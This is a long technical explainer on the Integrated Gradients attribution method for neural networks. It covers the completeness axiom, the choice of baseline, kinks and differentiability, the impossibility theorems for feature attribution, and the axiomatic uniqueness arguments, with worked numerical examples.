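# Integrated Gradients: the completeness axiom, the choice of baseline and the error of the numerical sum

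## What Integrated Gradients computes

Integrated Gradients explains a single output of a neural network by giving each input feature, such as a pixel of an image, a number for its share of that output. It computes these numbers by adding up gradients along a path through the space of inputs. This requires no change to the network and no retraining, only repeated calls to the gradient routine already in deep learning libraries. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Several later methods also add up gradients along a path, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls Integrated Gradients the most widely used of the family.

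### Features, attributions and scores

A trained network is a function F that takes a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns a result. For an image classifier, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. An attribution method takes the function and one input and returns n attributions, one for each input number, or feature. A positive attribution means that the feature raised the result, and a negative one means that it lowered it. A feature can raise or lower the result only relative to some reference, so the method also needs a reference input, called the baseline x′.

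Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, give the example of a hospital patient whose predicted risk of Alzheimer's disease is higher than a standard patient's. If the model is linear, F(x) = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, an obvious way to split the excess risk is to give feature i the share βᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), its coefficient times the difference between this patient's value and the standard patient's. If the model adds 0.01 to the risk for each year of age and the patient is ten years older, this attributes 0.1 of the excess to age. The shares add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′). Neural networks are not linear and have no fixed coefficients, and Integrated Gradients is one way of extending this method to them.

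The method divides up a single number, the score, and a classifier offers two candidates for it. The network first computes one raw number per class, the logit z_c. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

y_c = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The 2017 paper defines F as a function with values between 0 and 1, which fits a probability, while Sarpong and Commey use the logit. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, argue for the probability. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a feature that raises all the logits equally can receive a large attribution for one class's logit without making that class more probable.

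Others prefer the logit, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) do for DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. DeepLIFT is a related method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers to react to a planted trigger, so they knew in advance which pixels drove the prediction. In their tests, the path-integral methods did better on logits. The algebra of Lerma and Lucas is right, but their trials used other methods, so the results of Yang and colleagues probably deserve more weight here. The two scores give different attributions, so a reader needs to know which score is being attributed.

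### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

The gradient of the score at an input is a list of n slopes. The i-th slope, the partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the score changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount and the other features stay fixed. For a linear model, this rate is the coefficient βᵢ at every input. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) observes that the gradient is therefore the natural counterpart of these coefficients for a deep network. This also suggests an attribution method that needs little computation, gradient × input, which multiplies each feature's slope at the input by the feature's value.

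In a nonlinear model, though, the slope varies with the inputs. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, illustrate the problem this can cause with the example of a firm that buys goods abroad. Its expenditure is the product of the amount it buys, the unit price and the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so expenditure rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the slope at the final values gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate. These add up to 130.5, about one and a half times the actual rise.

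Slopes at the input can also be far too small. This happens under saturation, when the score has flattened out by the time it reaches the input, so that gradients are near zero although the features matter. The 2017 paper illustrates it with a network that has one feature and one ReLU. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a standard component of neural networks that passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The network is

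f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Below x = 1, f(x) = x, with a slope of 1. From x = 1 upwards, the ReLU outputs 0 and f stays at 1, with a slope of 0. With 0 as the baseline and 2 as the input, the score rises from 0 to 1, and since the network has only one feature, that feature must account for the whole rise. But the gradient at the input is 0, so gradient × input gives 2 × 0 = 0.

Integrated Gradients averages the slope over the whole range from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. The function has a kink at x = 1 and no slope there, but a single point does not affect the average. Potts ran both methods on this network in a course notebook and also got 0 and 1.

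Shrikumar and colleagues give a version with two features, i₁ and i₂, in which the output rises with i₁ + i₂ until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat. At i₁ = i₂ = 1, both slopes are 0. Setting either feature alone to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so deleting features one at a time and measuring the change in output also fails. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature ½.

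To see whether gradients saturate in a working network as well as in toy functions, Sundararajan and colleagues tested a 22-layer classifier with the GoogleNet architecture on thirty random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They scaled each photograph's pixel intensities from zero up to their true values and recorded the probability of the top class along the way. The probability flattened for every image, and for most of them it did so by a fifth of full intensity. The logits flattened too, so the softmax cannot be the only cause. The paper hypothesizes, but does not test, that gradients saturate when the network has learned a feature well and the input lies far from the decision boundary.

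One photograph of a reflex camera shows the practical consequence. The network gave the right label a probability of 0.9938, yet most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of or above the camera. When the researchers blacked out those regions, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the prediction evidently did not depend on those pixels. Thirty images and one network are a small sample, but *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the same early rise and long plateau for a later classifier, Inception V4.

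### The formula

For an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The expression x′ + α(x − x′) is an interpolated input that moves in a straight line from the baseline at α = 0 to the input at α = 1. If the baseline is a black image, the interpolated inputs are darker copies of the photograph, as in the experiment with the thirty images. The partial derivative is the slope of the score with respect to feature i at one such point, and the integral from 0 to 1 averages that slope over the line. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is the change in feature i from the baseline to the input. The formula is thus the linear formula βᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) with the average slope in place of the fixed coefficient, and the two are equal for a linear model.

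The factor in front may look like an arbitrary weighting, but it follows from the chain rule. Write the path as γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′) and let g(α) = F(γ(α)) be the score at position α. As α grows, all the features move at once, and the chain rule adds up their effects on the score:

g′(α) = Σᵢ ∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(α)

Here γᵢ′(α) is the rate at which feature i changes with α. On the straight line γᵢ(α) = x′ᵢ + α(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), this rate is the constant xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The i-th term of the sum is feature i's contribution to the rate of change of the score at α. Integrating that term from 0 to 1 gives the feature's total contribution along the path, and the constant xᵢ − x′ᵢ moves outside the integral as the factor in the formula. The integrated terms for all features add up to g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness.

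The factor also puts the attributions in units of the score, because a slope is measured in score per unit of the feature and the factor is a difference in the feature.

The importing firm is a useful check because its integrals are easy to do by hand. Along the straight line, the amount is 4 + α, the price is 1 + 11α and the exchange rate is 1 + 0.5α. The slope for the amount is the price times the exchange rate, which averages about 8.58 along the line. The amount changes by 1, so its share is also about 8.58. The price's share is 11 times an average slope of about 5.67, and the exchange rate's share is 0.5 times an average slope of about 30.17.

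| Variable | Change | Share from the slope at the final values | Share from Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 4 to 5 | 18 | 8.58 |
| Price | 1 to 12 | 82.5 | 62.33 |
| Exchange rate | 1 to 1.5 | 30 | 15.08 |
| Sum (true change: 86) | | 130.5 | 86 (after rounding) |

### Where the method came from

Before the integral was used in deep learning, economists used it to divide the cost of a service among several users when the total bill is not just the sum of what each would cost alone. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a theory of how to value the players in games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. *Internal Telephone Billing Rates* (1978), by Billera, Heath and Raanan, used the theory to set telephone charges for an organisation that buys its service in bulk and has to recover the whole cost from many small users, at rates they will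 accept as fair. Samet and Tauman record that Cornell University adopted the scheme for its internal telephone bills. According to *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988), two pairs of researchers had by 1982 justified the same prices with axioms stated in purely economic terms.

Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*, give the price per unit of good i as

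Pᵢ(F, a) = ∫₀¹ ∂F(ta)/∂xᵢ dt

where F is now the cost function and a the list of quantities. They invite the reader to imagine production growing from nothing to a, with all goods in fixed proportion, while each good pays its current marginal cost. The average of those charges is its price. Multiplying the price by the quantity aᵢ gives the Integrated Gradients formula with a baseline of zero.

Sun and Sundararajan extended the idea from costs that start at zero to a change between any two points, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan then applied it to neural networks. The match with economics is close but imperfect. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that in cost sharing, extra demand can only raise the total cost, so no one's share is negative, whereas an input feature can lower a network's score. Theorems about cost shares therefore need checking before anyone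 applies them to networks.

The 2017 paper applied the method to five networks, mostly to find out what they had learned. For a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, the attributions clustered on a few spots that looked like lesions. In a translation system they linked "und" to "and" and "morgen" to "morning". A model that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for had picked up sensible cues such as "how many", but it also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. The most convincing case came from chemistry, where several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions despite having different neighbours. That led the researchers to a flaw in the network's architecture, which they could confirm without trusting the attributions. The other examples rest on the authors' judgement that the results looked sensible. (The fifth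 network was the image classifier.)

### What the user has to choose

Applying the formula requires choosing a baseline, a path from the baseline to the input, and the number and placement of the steps, which are the points where the computer evaluates the gradient to approximate the integral. Integrated Gradients always uses a straight line as the path, and any other path gives a different path method.

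These choices change the attributions even in the toy networks. With a baseline of 1 instead of 0, the one-feature network gives its feature an attribution of 0, because f(1) and f(2) are equal. In the two-feature network, a path that raises i₁ first and then i₂ gives all the credit to i₁, whereas the straight line splits it evenly. With a single step in the one-feature network, the attribution is 2 if the gradient is taken a quarter of the way from 0 to 2, and 0 if it is taken at the input, the same as gradient × input. According to *Integrated Gradients*, a documentation page for the PyTorch library Captum, the software uses an all-zero baseline and a standard integration rule unless the user specifies otherwise, so it is easy to run the method without noticing that these are choices.

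## Completeness: what the sum of the attributions guarantees

A method is complete if, for every input x and baseline x′, its attributions add up to the change in the score between them:

A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness most useful where people use the score as a number, as when an insurer sets a premium from a customer's credit data. If the baseline's score is close to zero, a reader can ignore the baseline and treat the attributions as shares of the score. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to each attribution's size and sign. For example, an attribution of −0.2 means the feature lowered the score by 0.2 between the baseline and the input.

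### The proof

Write the straight line as γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′). Then:

1. Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ dα, by the definition of the method.
2. = ∫₀¹ Σᵢ ∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(α) dα, because a sum of integrals is the integral of the sum, and xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the rate γᵢ′(α) at which feature i changes.
3. = ∫₀¹ (d/dα) F(γ(α)) dα, by the chain rule.
4. = F(γ(1)) − F(γ(0)), by the fundamental theorem of calculus: integrating a rate of change gives the total change.
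5. = F(x) − F(x′), because the line starts at the baseline and ends at the input.

The step from line 2 to line 4 applies the fundamental theorem for line integrals, also called the gradient theorem. The theorem also holds for curved paths, so every path method is complete.

### Sensitivity(a)

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted attribution methods to pass a minimal test called Sensitivity(a). If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. Gradient × input fails this test on the one-feature ReLU network, where it attributes 0 to the feature responsible for the whole rise in the score.

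Integrated Gradients passes this test. Every feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline gets an attribution of 0, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0. By completeness, the one feature that differs must then receive all of F(x) − F(x′), which is not zero.

The 2017 paper presents Sensitivity(a) as a consequence of completeness alone. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* corrects this by pointing out that a complete method could attribute the whole difference in output to a feature that did not change. For a path method, the argument works if the path is monotone, meaning that no feature reverses direction. A feature with equal start and end values then stays constant along the path, so its attribution is zero.

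A path that doubles back can break the rule. One example uses F(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). Only x₁ differs between the two points, and the score rises from 0 to 1. A path could first raise x₂ to 1, then raise x₁ to 1, and finally lower x₂ back to 0. The score would stay at 0 until x₂ started to fall, then rise to 1. The attributions would be 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, which sum to the change in score even though x₂ has the same value in the baseline and the input.

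### When the gradient is missing along the path

The chain rule in line 3 requires F to have a gradient on the path, but ReLU networks have kinks where there is none. The 2017 paper requires F to be continuous and differentiable "almost everywhere", meaning everywhere except on a set of zero volume. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) explains why this condition is not enough.

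One counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 at almost every point. Integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. To exclude such functions, Lerma and Lucas require F to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that the score never changes by more than a fixed constant K times the distance moved.

The other problem can arise in ordinary networks. A line in a plane has zero area, so a function can be differentiable almost everywhere in the plane and still have no gradient at any point on the line that Integrated Gradients follows. The standard example is F(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The whole path lies on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, where the function has a kink and its partial derivatives do not exist, so the attributions are undefined.

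The 2021 proof therefore also requires F to be differentiable along the path itself, at γ(α) for almost every α between 0 and 1. With both conditions, F(γ(α)) is a Lipschitz function of α, so the fundamental theorem of calculus applies and the five-line argument is valid.

The attributions exist on either side of the diagonal, but they differ completely between the two sides. With input (1, 0.9), x₁ is larger all along the path and receives the full 1, whereas with input (0.9, 1), x₂ receives it. Exact ties are also plausible in practice. Many image networks use max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. If a photograph contains a patch of uniform colour and the baseline is black, the patch stays uniform along the whole path, and the values the network computes from neighbouring parts of it can stay tied.

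Software still returns attributions in such cases. Deep learning libraries generally set the slope of a ReLU at 0 to 0, so a programmer who writes max(x₁, x₂) as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gets attributions of 0 and 1, while one who writes it as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gets 1 and 0. Both pairs sum to 1, so checking the sum would not reveal the problem.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn approach kinks by smoothing them. They replace each ReLU in a network with a softplus function,

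s_k(z) = ln(1 + exp(kz)) / k

which has no kink and comes ever closer to the ReLU as k grows. Completeness holds for the smoothed networks without any special condition. The attributions of the smoothed networks converge to those of the original, provided that almost all of the path lies in a region where the original network is smooth and the gradients converge. The region fills the whole input space except for a set of zero volume, but a particular path can still miss it, as the diagonal does for max(x₁, x₂). In that example, smoothing gives ½ to each feature for every k. That is a sensible convention for ties, though it is not the Integrated Gradients attribution of max(x₁, x₂), which does not exist.

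### What the sum leaves open

Completeness is a single equation, so it does not determine the individual attributions, of which a photograph can have more than 100,000. A method that gave every feature the same amount, (F(x) − F(x′))/n, would also be complete. For the importing firm, it would assign 28.67 each to the amount, the price and the exchange rate, whereas Integrated Gradients attributes most of the rise to the price. The equal split also satisfies Sensitivity(a), because a non-zero difference divided by n is still non-zero. A further axiom, called dummy, rules it out by requiring an attribution of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on.

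More serious methods can also divide the same total differently. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory and underlies the popular SHAP method, switches features one at a time from their baseline to their input values and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compare it with Integrated Gradients on the function (x₁ − x′₁)¹⁰⁰(x₂ − x′₂), at an input two units above the baseline in both features. The total to divide is 2¹⁰¹. The Shapley value gives each feature half, while Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a hundred times as much as x₂. Both divisions are complete, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the one from Integrated Gradients more equitable because x₁ enters the product a hundred times.

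The disagreement comes from the interaction between the two features. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that if a function depends on a single feature, completeness and the dummy axiom together require that feature to get f(xⱼ) − f(x′ⱼ) and all the others to get 0.

The sum also doesn't limit the size of individual attributions, because positive and negative ones can cancel. For F = 100(x₁ − x₂), baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the attributions are +100 and −100 and the total is 0. Expressing an attribution as a percentage of the total can therefore mislead when the total is small. Cancellation can also happen within a single feature. The function f(x) = x(2 − x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 2. With baseline 0 and input 2, any complete method must give x an attribution of 0, even though x is the only feature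 the score depends on.

The total depends on which score the user explains. Suppose a two-class network gives both classes a logit of 2 at the baseline. If one logit is 8 at the input and the other is still 2, the total for the class with the higher logit is 6 when the score is its logit and about 0.498 when the score is its probability, which rises from 0.5 to 0.998. If both logits rise to 8, the logit total is still 6 but the probability total is 0. Completeness holds in each case, so it doesn't determine which score to explain.

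### The impossibility theorem

For a function of one feature, a complete method that satisfies the dummy axiom uses only the score at two points. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, build a general negative result on this fact. They consider a user who sees the attributions and wants to know how a small change in one feature would affect the score. In a task called recourse, a rejected loan applicant might ask whether a higher credit score would raise the predicted chance of approval. A hospital might ask whether an X-ray model reacts to a watermark, a spurious feature.

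The user has to choose between two hypotheses, such as "the score rises with this feature" and "the score falls". Any rule for choosing on the basis of the attributions has two success rates. Specificity is the lowest probability of accepting "rises" across all models for which it is true. Sensitivity, in this statistical sense, is the lowest probability of accepting "falls" across all models for which that is true. According to the theorem,

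specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin without using the attributions achieves equality, with ½ for each, and no rule based on the attributions can have a better guarantee.

The theorem has four premises:

- The method is complete.
- The method is linear, in a narrower sense than usual: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution is the same as if its own function were the whole model.
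- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain any local behaviour that the user wants to test, continued outside the neighbourhood by straight-line pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.
- The baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user is asking about.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear in this sense.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input and have the same attribution. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and the neighbourhood from 0.8 to 1.2, and connect the values in each row of this table with straight lines:

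| Behaviour near the input | f(0) | f(0.8) | f(1) | f(1.2) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Falling | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each function depends on one feature, so all three attributions are f(1) − f(0) = 1. Changing f(0) to 1 in every row would make them all 0. The same construction can pair any local behaviour with any attribution, because the line outside the neighbourhood can be chosen to reach whatever baseline value the sum requires. A feature can therefore have a positive attribution even if raising it does not raise the score, and a zero attribution even if it is relevant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result.

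The flat function is a case of saturation, where a gradient of 0 looked wrong as a share of the rise from the baseline. For someone who wants to know what a small change would do, 0 is right and 1 is misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to determine reliably whether the score is sensitive to a feature if the neighbourhood is small enough, whereas a complete and linear method cannot, however small the neighbourhood. Integrated Gradients correctly measures a change from a baseline, but people often read the result as a prediction of what a small change would do.

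Both success rates are worst cases, so one pair of awkward models is enough to prove the theorem. It doesn't show how often the user would be misled about a typical model. The paper calculates an average only for models f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, with n at least 2 and a drawn from a standard normal distribution. The paper states that if xⁿ averages between ½ and 1 over the baselines, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of these models. But the proof also assumes that the baselines average 0, a condition missing from the statement. Without it, the result can fail. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, the signs disagree for only about 2% of models.

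### Tests on trained networks

The same paper reports experiments on five sets of tabular data, including credit approvals and the ages of abalone, and three sets of small images. The researchers trained ten networks on each and picked twenty test examples. To measure how the output actually behaved near each example, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output at twenty points. They then checked whether the attribution predicted the better direction to move the feature (recourse), and whether its size predicted an unusually large change in the output (spurious features). For Integrated Gradients they used 20 steps and two baselines, one setting every feature to its average and the other setting every feature to its minimum.

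Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The minimum baseline generally did better than the average one, though often not by enough to be useful. The image results are weak evidence against Integrated Gradients in particular, because every method did about as badly there, including the plain gradient. The tabular results are stronger evidence, because three local methods did much better than chance on some of those tasks: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and LIME, which fits a linear model around the input.

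### Replies and ways around the theorem

One objection is that training may rarely produce the awkward models. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) discusses this objection for similar negative results about feature visualisation, a technique that creates images to show what parts of a network respond to. Its counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but predicting how often it would learn them requires knowing which functions training tends to produce, which is an open problem. For attribution, the experiments on eight datasets partly answer the objection.

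Explanation methods that give up completeness can still face this kind of result. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves a comparable theorem for counterfactual explanations, which show the user a changed input that would have led to a different decision. If the model could be any continuous function with values between 0 and 1, these explanations are uninformative unless they meet an added stability condition. The proof does not use completeness, so much of the problem must come from allowing so many possible models.

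Taimeskhanov and Garreau likewise read the impossibility theorem as a result of overly general assumptions. Their own proposal drops completeness and dummy and keeps linearity. Another option is to restrict the models. Limiting how steep they can be does not help, as Bilodeau and colleagues note, but limiting how sharply they bend does. If the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, its average along the straight line differs from the gradient at the input by at most

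M × ‖x − x′‖ / 2

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance from the baseline to the input. When this bound is smaller than a feature's slope at the input, the attribution divided by xᵢ − x′ᵢ has the same sign as that slope. Few users could rely on this in practice, since ReLU networks bend abruptly at their kinks and image baselines tend to be far from the input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a related bound for a broad family of complete methods. It assumes that small changes in a model's output cause only small changes in the attributions, which is not true of Integrated Gradients, because a ripple of tiny height can have steep slopes.

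Attributions at many inputs can support conclusions that attributions at one input cannot. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a feature's SHAP value can be 0 at every point in the data even though the model depends on that feature. But the paper also proves that if the value is 0 at every combination of the features' individual values, including combinations that never occur in the data, the model does not depend on the feature on any of those combinations, and the user can discard it. To check this in practice, the user shuffles each column of the data before computing the SHAP values. The guarantee applies to SHAP and to a global question, so it would not help the loan applicant.

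For local questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many nearby inputs. They estimate that, if the score cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to check ten pixels for a watermark effect with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so they also call for methods that optimise directly for the user's task.

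*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents its method as an answer to that call. The method learns a ranking of a language model's internal components by testing how well the model performs when only the top-ranked ones keep their normal values. Adding a constant to every component's score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the scores need not sum to any particular total and the theorem does not apply. That alone does not make the ranking informative, and the evidence for it comes from benchmark results. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how much of a model's behaviour the selected components preserve, the method averaged 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. It also beat a tuned version of Integrated Gradients in the paper's own comparison.

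## The other axioms, and whether they single out one method

Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, so the case for Integrated Gradients also depends on other axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find a convincing experimental test of an attribution method. Suppose a researcher blacks out the pixels with the largest attributions and the score barely moves. The method may have picked the wrong pixels, the network may be behaving oddly, or the altered image may be unlike anything the network saw in training. Axioms avoid this ambiguity by specifying how a method must behave on every function. If only one method satisfies a list of axioms, anyone who accepts the list must also accept the method. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that Integrated Gradients was unique in this way. Their argument has two gaps, both of which later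 work closed by adding stronger axioms.

### Five axioms

| Axiom | Requirement | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. | x₁ and ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) are the same function, so x₁ gets the same attribution in both. |
| Dummy, or Sensitivity(b) | A feature that the function does not depend on gets 0. | For F(x₁, x₂) = x₁², x₂ gets 0. |
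| Linearity | The attributions for aF + bG are a times those for F plus b times those for G. | If a model averages the scores of two networks, its attributions are the averages of theirs. |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes the function, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions. | For x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), each feature gets ½. |
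| Affine scale invariance | Changing a feature's unit or zero point, and adjusting the model to match, leaves the attributions unchanged. | A temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. |

Affine scale invariance comes from work on cost sharing and entered the argument later. The other four were in the 2017 paper.

Integrated Gradients satisfies all five axioms. It depends only on the gradient of the function, which is the same however a programmer builds the network. It is linear because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. A feature that the function ignores has a slope of 0 everywhere. If two interchangeable features start equal and end equal, they stay equal along the straight line, so their slopes match. A change of unit multiplies xᵢ − x′ᵢ by a constant and divides the slope by the same constant, so their product is unchanged.

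Gradient × input fails the temperature test because its attribution depends on the unit. If a score rises by 0.01 per degree Celsius, a temperature of 20 °C gets an attribution of 0.2. In Fahrenheit, the slope is about 0.0056 and the same temperature is 68 °F, so the attribution is about 0.38. Integrated Gradients with the freezing point as its baseline gives 0.2 in both units.

A network often has more parameters than it needs, so training can arrive at different weights that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for implementation invariance because they think attributions should not depend on which of these weights training reaches. That is reasonable for dividing an output among the inputs, but someone who studies how a network computes its answer may care about the differences between those weights.

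### Which rival methods fail

The 2017 paper uses one small function against four rival methods:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation send a signal backwards from the output to the input and discard it at any ReLU where it is negative. When x₁ = 3 and x₂ rises from 0 to 1, f falls from 2 to 1. The signal that reaches ReLU(x₂) is negative, so both methods give x₂ an attribution of 0 even though it is the only feature that changed, which violates Sensitivity(a).

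DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass that test, but their attributions can depend on how the network is built. Compare f with

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner expressions differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both functions are 0, so f and g are the same function. The score rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1).

DeepLIFT replaces slopes with ratios of finite changes. Under its Rescale rule, the calculation goes as follows:

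- In f, the sum inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1. Of that change of 2, x₁ contributes 3 and x₂ contributes −1. The outer ReLU turns a change of 2 into a change of 1, so DeepLIFT halves both contributions, to 1.5 and −0.5.
- In g, x₁ − 1 rises from −1 to 2, and the inner ReLU turns this change of 3 into a change of 2. The outer ReLU passes everything on, so the attributions are 2 and −1.

Both networks remove one unit of the increase before the score starts to rise. In f the outer ReLU removes it and DeepLIFT divides the reduction between both features, while in g the inner ReLU removes it and DeepLIFT assigns the whole reduction to x₁. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, because the score is flat along the first half of the straight line and then has slopes of 1 in x₁ and −1 in x₂.

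Layer-wise relevance propagation has no baseline. It works backwards from the score, dividing what each neuron receives among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If constants such as the −1 take no share, the results match DeepLIFT's: 1.5 and −0.5 for f, 2 and −1 for g. If constants do take a share, the features get 3 and −1 in both networks. The example is then no longer a counterexample, but the features' attributions add up to 2, while the score is 1.

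Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the failure to the chain rule, which holds for slopes but not in general for ratios of finite changes. Their formula does not show this, because it covers only a single chain of quantities, where the intermediate changes cancel and the rule holds unless a denominator is zero. The rule can fail when a neuron combines several inputs, as the outer ReLU in f does, applying the same ratio of ½ to both features.

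### The uniqueness argument of 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues argue in four steps:

1. An attribution method should satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance.
2. Only path methods satisfy all four, according to a theorem on cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004.
3. An attribution method should also preserve symmetry.
4. Among path methods, only the straight line preserves symmetry.

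Step 2 has to include averages of path methods, because if two methods satisfy the four axioms, so does their average. The researchers point out that some averages, including the Shapley value, also preserve symmetry. They therefore claim that Integrated Gradients is unique among methods that use a single path, and the main reason they give for using a single path is that using many takes more computation.

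The function x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), illustrates the idea behind step 4. Lerma and Lucas draw the path as a curve across a unit square. The attribution of x₁ is the area under the curve, and the attribution of x₂ is the area above it. The path (t, t²) gives ⅓ to x₁ and ⅔ to x₂, while the diagonal gives ½ to each.

A path that crosses the diagonal could still have equal areas on both sides, so the proof needs a function that changes only along one stretch of the path. This stretch leaves the diagonal at (a, a), returns at (b, b) and stays on one side in between. The function clips both features to the range from a to b, subtracts a from each, and multiplies the results. It is symmetric, but one feature gets more credit than the other along that stretch. Lerma and Lucas also had to correct the function in the original proof, because its definition gave two different values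 in one region.

### Paths that double back

Friedman's theorem assumes that supplying nothing costs nothing and that the cost function has continuous derivatives. As is usual in cost sharing, it also assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that no one's share is negative. Neural networks don't always meet these conditions, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* shows that step 2 fails without them.

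The counterexample uses the same path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) that violated Sensitivity(a), but applies it to F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. The path raises x₂, then raises x₁, then lowers x₂ again. The score rises by 1 as x₁ increases and falls by 1 as x₂ decreases, so the attributions are 1 and −1. This method satisfies all four axioms. But F never decreases as either feature grows, so neither a monotone path nor an average of monotone paths can give a negative attribution here.

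The detour is still a path, so a weaker version of step 2 might hold, in which every method that satisfies the four axioms is an average of path methods, some with paths that double back. The 2022 paper leaves that question open, but it shows that any such result would have to limit the length of the paths. For x₁x₂, each clockwise circuit of the unit square adds 1 to the attribution of x₁ and subtracts 1 from that of x₂, so an average over paths with more and more circuits may not converge.

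Two uniqueness claims from 2020 have the same gap. One assumes that any method satisfying linearity and affine scale invariance can be written as a difference between two sets of cost shares. The paper refutes this for functions of one feature with the method F(x′) − F(x), which satisfies both axioms but always has the wrong sign.

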